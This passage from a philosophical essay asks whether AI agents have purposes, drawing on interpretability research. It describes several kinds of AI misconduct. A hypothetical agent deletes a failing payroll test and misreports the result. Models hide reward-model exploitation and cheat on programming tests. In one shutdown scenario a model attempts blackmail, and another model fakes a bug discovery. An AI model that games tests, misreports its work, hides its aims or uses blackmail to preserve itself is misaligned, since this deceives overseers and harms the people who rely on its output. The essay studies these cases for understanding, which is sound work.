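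However, something can have a function without having a purpose of its own, as the heart does, since it doesn't want anything. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words that language models produce, but Freire and colleagues argue similarly that even if the words have meaning because of their function, it does not follow that the model means anything by them.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing things, having goals, expecting results, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has some of them, and an AI agent that books a cinema ticket has more. They say that for now people set most of the goals of AI systems, and the systems work out only the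 plans and sub-goals for themselves.

Their example of AlphaZero suggests that this division is less neat than it sounds. AlphaZero's designers made winning at chess its goal, but it learned which positions were worth having by playing against itself, and it found moves that nobody had taught it. If it gave up a queen to reach a better position, explaining the sacrifice would require its own evaluation of the position as well as its designers' aim. This comes close to valuation, although Mises would have looked for some uneasiness behind it. People who think that goals come from an organism's need to keep itself alive would find the example less convincing, because nothing happens to AlphaZero if it loses.

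Chai and Railton also warn that AI agents lack the long history of selection that favoured sociable dispositions in humans. Even if training gives an agent aims, it may not also give it the restraints that usually accompany aims in people.

### An agent deletes a failing test

Imagine a developer asks a coding agent to make a payroll program pass all its tests. One of the twelve fails because the program miscalculates overtime. The agent changes the overtime code twice, but the test still fails. It then deletes the file containing the test, runs the other eleven, and reports that all tests pass. The report is literally true, but employees will still get the wrong pay.

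| Position | What the agent did | What it intended |
|---|---|---|
| List | Chose to delete the test, if it meets his three conditions | To make the tests pass, if that goal made the difference |
| Searle | Ran a program that removed a file | Nothing; only the people who built and used it had intentions |
| Freire and colleagues | Carried out a task in a way that invites words such as "cheated" | The words are no evidence that it intended anything |
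| Shanahan and colleagues | Played a programmer who cuts corners, and really removed the file | The character appears to intend to hide the failure; the model intends nothing |
| Selection theories | Did the kind of thing that training had rewarded | Perhaps to pass tests, if that is what earned the rewards |
| Chai and Railton | Formed and carried out a sub-goal | To reach the goal that the developer had set |

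The agent might also have judged the test to be faulty, or have been trying to please the developer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such questions are harder for language models than for animals. We can safely guess that an animal wants food or safety, and then work out what it believes from its behaviour. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help much, because its answer is another output of the model that produced the deletion.

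List's criterion for causal control is the one he and Menzies used for desires. By that standard, the goal of making the tests pass controlled the deletion if the agent would have left the file alone without that goal and deleted it in similar circumstances with it. Engineers could check both conditions far more thoroughly than anyone can with people. If they have saved everything the agent had to work with, they can return the agent to the moment before the deletion, change one sentence in its instructions, and run it a thousand times.

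Suppose they lock the file. An agent that aims only to make the tests pass might write the expected overtime figure directly into the program, while one that thinks the test is faulty would be more likely to say so. Or suppose the developer mentions that she will run her own copy of all twelve tests. If an agent takes this in and deletes the file anyway, it is not deleting the file to get past her check, by the criterion Anscombe applied to the man at the pump.

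If trivial changes of wording determined whether the agent deleted the file, the goal would not be what made the difference, and List would have to say that the agent lacked control. If the deletions closely followed the goal, that would be good evidence of a purpose, but it would not rule out an anti-rational agent with the opposite values. It would not persuade Searle either, who could say that the experiment shows only what the program does.

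### Prediction, responsibility and moral status

The agent's purpose matters most immediately because it affects what we should expect the agent to do next. An agent that aims to make tests pass will probably find other ways to do so in tasks nobody has tried, but an agent playing a careless programmer may behave well once its instructions describe a careful one.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) thinks nobody can make such predictions with confidence. He imagines a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, we have no reason to trust its next answer, because the only theory of the device is the table itself. He believes the same is true of neural networks, since a theory of one would have to list billions of numbers. But the neighbour predicts what the man on the ladder will do without any theory of his neurons. Stable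 goals give us a short theory of what an agent will do, though Worden is right to expect surprises from an agent that has none.

Responsibility requires more than purposes. List thinks it requires free will and an ability to think in moral terms, which animals largely lack. Chai and Railton would for now hold an AI system's producer or user responsible. That seems right for the payroll program, since the company could have trained the agent differently and the developer could have stopped it from deleting files.

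Chai and Railton find it harder to say who is responsible if a driverless car that has passed every safety standard causes an accident although the person on board took due care. They suggest that the law might treat AI agents somewhat as it treats corporations, which it can fine or break up even though they have no single mind and no moral feelings. But a fine influences a corporation through people who stand to lose money. An AI agent may have finished its work before anyone complains, and its makers may have replaced the model by then. Chai and Railton acknowledge that the responsible agent will often be hard to identify.

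Whether anyone can wrong an AI system is a separate question. List argues that a system could have free will without any experiences, and that a being could have experiences without being able to choose or control anything. So even if the agent deleted the test on purpose, it may not mind when somebody restores the file.

Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned towards rejecting the view that current AI systems were conscious. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI systems with experiences exist was 1% for 2024 and 70% for 2100. These are opinions on a subject with no accepted theory, and the philosophers were surveyed before most of the systems now in dispute existed.

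Some philosophers think that a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. If they are right, and wanting requires no feeling, then restoring the file might harm the agent slightly. Few people would say that a company, which has no feelings, is itself harmed in any way that matters morally when it sells fewer hats than it wanted to. This suggests that unsatisfied desires matter for their own sake only in beings that can feel.

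## What the inside of AI models shows about their goals

Mises thought science had to take people's valuations as given because nobody knew how physical events produce them. But engineers can record every *weight* in an AI model (a number fixed by training) and every *activation* (a number the model computes as it processes a particular text). They can also change any of these numbers and run the model again. So if people still disagree about a model's goals, a lack of physical data cannot be the whole reason.

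In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis set out the general problem of how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. (Davidson had set a similar task the year before, but allowed only behaviour as evidence.) Lewis said his own task was not a real-life one, because nobody knows that much about anyone. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we come close to knowing that much about AI systems.

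### From numbers to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers that a series of layers then updates. A single unit in these layers usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading units one at a time explains little. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a way around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, where they worked:

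1. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate the units of the first. It has 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once.
2. They read passages of text in which a feature was active, and labelled it accordingly, for example "Texas".
3. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to a particular answer.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or added the activity corresponding to a feature, and checked whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

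When researchers gave a language model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". They traced the model's internal activity from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had not just repeated a memorised sentence about Dallas.

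The fourth step matters most, because the labels are human guesses and the second model copies the first imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they describe are ones where it worked.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

One language model appeared to plan its rhymes before writing the lines that led to them, even though training teaches such models to predict one token at a time. Researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed too.

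They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since proposed much simpler tests for this kind of planning and applied them to rhymes and question answering.

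The planned word resembles an intention more closely than the readiness potential does, because it concerns a particular result and the model chooses earlier words to suit that result. The surgeons' electrodes gave patients only an urge to move. Adding "green" changed a whole series of words so that they led up to it, which means that, by List's standard, the planned word made the difference to the line.

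It is less clear what the plan is about. The researchers present a line ending in "a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word, and we cannot tell which from the label. This is the old question about the frog, and knowing every number in the model has not answered it. The plan also lasts only one line, and the model was writing a rhyme because someone had asked for one.

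### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a cheaper way to read a model, which they call the *Jacobian lens*. They calculate how a small change to the activations in one layer would change the activations in the last layer, from which the model produces its words. They average this effect over a thousand texts, and then score every token in the model's vocabulary:

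scores = W · norm(J · h)

- h is the list of activations in the chosen layer at one point in the text.
- J is the average effect of changing h on the last layer, at that point and later.
- "norm" rescales the result.
- W is the table of numbers that the model itself uses to turn its last activations into scores for tokens.

The top-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Because of the averaging, the lens can pick up a word that the model is ready to use but never says. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps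 produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in two larger models.

The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhymes. When the researchers replaced the word a model had planned for the end of a line, "fight", with "light", the ending changed from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". Outsiders cannot examine the Claude models this way, but *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

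The lens detects only part of what guides a model. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using the representations the lens detects still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. So the information that a passage is in Spanish can guide a model by at least two routes, and the lens shows only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might also miss a well-practised harmful habit.

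### Looking for a goal

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens can reveal a goal by applying it to a model that other researchers had given a secret one. That model had learned that the programs scoring its answers in training had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. It had also learned to write answers that fit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was unrelated to either. In an ordinary version of the model, neither word was in the top 25 for any question.

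This is a useful warning sign, but it does not identify the goal. Training had given the model both a belief about biased rewards and a habit of pleasing the scorers, and the two words fit either one equally well. The researchers also knew which words to look for, while someone with no suspicions would have had to notice them among words such as "assistant" and "chat".

Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming tasks, including writing a program that checks credit-card numbers. That task offered no chance to cheat, yet as the model began its answer, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". For an ordinary model, it showed "code" and "request". The researchers call this a representation of deceptive intent. But such words were already prominent in an earlier version of the model, which had read documents about ways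 to cheat but had not yet been rewarded for cheating. The documents alone may have given it the intention, or may only have made the subject of cheating prominent.

In a third case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed the words "leverage" and "threatening". Yet the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so "leverage" was not a sign of a settled plan, and an honest secretary reading the same emails might think of the same word.

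The lens also produced "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised a test, so the researchers removed the activity corresponding to these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is better evidence than any list of words, because the researchers changed something that works like a belief and the model's behaviour changed in a way that makes sense. Even then, the model refused blackmail in most runs, on the grounds that it is wrong.

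But the experiment doesn't show what goal the model had in those 13 runs. It may have had the goal of staying in operation, but usually didn't act on it when it recognised a test. Or, once nothing marked the story as fiction, it may have continued it the way a story about a threatened machine might go.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a research programme that would answer such questions directly. He calls it *propositional interpretability*, because it looks for attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Its long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and credences (a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1). For the coding agent that deleted the overtime test, part of the log might read:

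| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | All the tests pass |
| Belief, credence 0.95 | If I delete the overtime test, the other eleven will pass |
| Goal | I delete the overtime test |
| Action | I delete the overtime test |

If the first two lines had instead recorded the goal of paying people correctly and the belief that the test was faulty, the agent would still have deleted the file, but the developer would have much less to worry about.

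One obstacle to identifying a model's goals is that most current methods find individual concepts rather than complete propositions. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even a complete proposition is not enough, since a system may represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, wants it, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens can return concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

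Some experiments recover whole propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read its activations, to identify what was on each square. When they changed the activations so that a black piece was represented as white, the network made moves that fit the changed board. Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, countries and the connection between them to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." But researchers have to decide beforehand what each probe will detect, while a thought log would have to include beliefs and goals that nobody expected.

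Other researchers have tried to change a model's beliefs. Meng and colleagues located the activity that led a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and altered the model so that it said Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as someone with that belief would. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the fact.

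He notes that this research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. Goals may well be harder to find than either. A sleeping man still wants his hat back, and a model might also have a lasting goal that is stored in its weights but inactive during the task researchers record.

The deeper obstacle is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes two main approaches, one based on the information a state carries, as in Dretske's theory, and the other on how the system uses the state. The first works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the second often can't settle which of several possible contents a state has. Theorists increasingly use both. But information is of little help with goals, because a goal usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

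According to a classic principle, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. To apply this principle, we have to know what the system believes.

### Two unknowns at once

Researchers want a tool that can tell when an AI system is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To check that the tool works, they need examples that they already know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't have enough such examples, because a language model's beliefs and goals are often both uncertain.

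In one experiment the researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When asked, it said that it was Qwen. At least three combinations of belief and goal would explain this:

| What it believes | What it aims to do | What its answer is |
|---|---|---|
| It is Gemini | Mislead the user | A lie |
| It is Gemini | Play a part | Role-play |
| It is Qwen | Tell the truth | An honest mistake |

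The researchers favour the third, because they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Other cases look more like role-play. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President, it described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. In scenarios from the same collection, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

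These follow-up questions narrow the possibilities, but each relies on an assumption about the model. If Gemini were determined to keep up a lie, it would also maintain the claim when questioned.

A false or misleading statement may also have no aim behind it. The paper gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Its owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog tries something else. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. Here too, the model may have been planning to avoid the penalty, or the rewards may only have strengthened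 a habit.

Looking inside the loan model might help to decide whether its behaviour comes from a plan or a habit. But a program that learns to recognise deception from a model's activations must be trained, or at least tested, on cases that someone has already labelled as deceptive or honest, as was also true of brain scanners. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training a model on documents that imply a false fact, so that they know what it believes. This doesn't always work, so they still have to find out whether the model believes the false fact.

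A system can have a predictable aim without any part of it representing that aim. A chess program may often win pieces by moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent who has noticed this can prepare for it. But the program may contain nothing that represents this kind of attack, because each instance results from a new search through the possible moves. If an AI model's aims were like this, an observer could use them to predict what the model will do but would find no feature inside it that corresponds to them.

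### Asking the model why

The easiest way to learn why a person did something is to ask, and we can ask a language model too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, some features produced an estimate near 92, while others used the final digits, 6 and 9, to give the sum's last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model instead said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

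According to the researchers, the model learned to add in one way and learned to describe adding in another, from the descriptions that people write. But this example concerns how the model reached its answer, and someone can be wrong about that kind of process and still be right about why they acted. Anscombe's man at the pump knows nothing about the substances in his nerve fibres, but he can still say truthfully that he is pumping to fill the cistern.

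Gurnee and colleagues studied reasons more directly by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people differ, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer for it with the option it had not preferred. Immediately after these words the lens showed a prominent "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. When they began its answer with a factual mistake, or with an obviously wrong claim about what somebody else would prefer, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. The researchers had chosen the option, so the model's arguments for it cannot have been the reasons for the choice. People do something similar when they defend a choice someone else made for them.

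Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers can, like an agent's notes, affect what the model does next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats this written reasoning as useful but not always faithful evidence. It reports that the most sophisticated deception in language models up to 2025 depended on reasoning in words. A future model might reason without words, or in a code that only looks like ordinary English.

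The blackmail experiment gives some support to the view that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. When the researchers removed the internal signs that the model had recognised a test, it almost stopped writing that the situation was a test. So what it wrote had depended on something that also affected what it did. But internal signs can appear before the model writes about them. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before any word suggesting deception appeared in its text.

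Changing the reasons a model would give can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical considerations relevant to the task. They then tested it without interruptions by having it summarise the work of an agent that had invented a bug. Graders scored its report from 0 (admitted the invention) to 1 (presented the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the model's internal activity for words such as "honestly" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal made no difference to the model without the training. In this case, at least, the considerations the model had learned to state also guided it when nobody asked for them.

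In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred a motive for what AI agents did in an incident it had investigated. Such an inference is most convincing if the agents' written reasoning, their internal activity and their behaviour in altered circumstances all point to the same motive, because any one of them can mislead by itself.

Access to a model's internals supplies a causal link that was largely missing for people. Researchers can change one internal state, leave nearly everything else as it was, and watch a rhyme, an answer or a decision change to match. They cannot yet tell whether that state is a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would be easier if one part of a model handled its values and another handled its plans, but the Jacobian lens finds facts, plans and suspicions in the same form, as words the model is ready to output.

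The lens ranks tokens, and we know that the top one has to do with deceit because we speak English. A researcher who had every number in the model but had never learned a human language would see the same token and could discover what happens when she removes it. But she would have to study how people use the word to find out that it means "fake".
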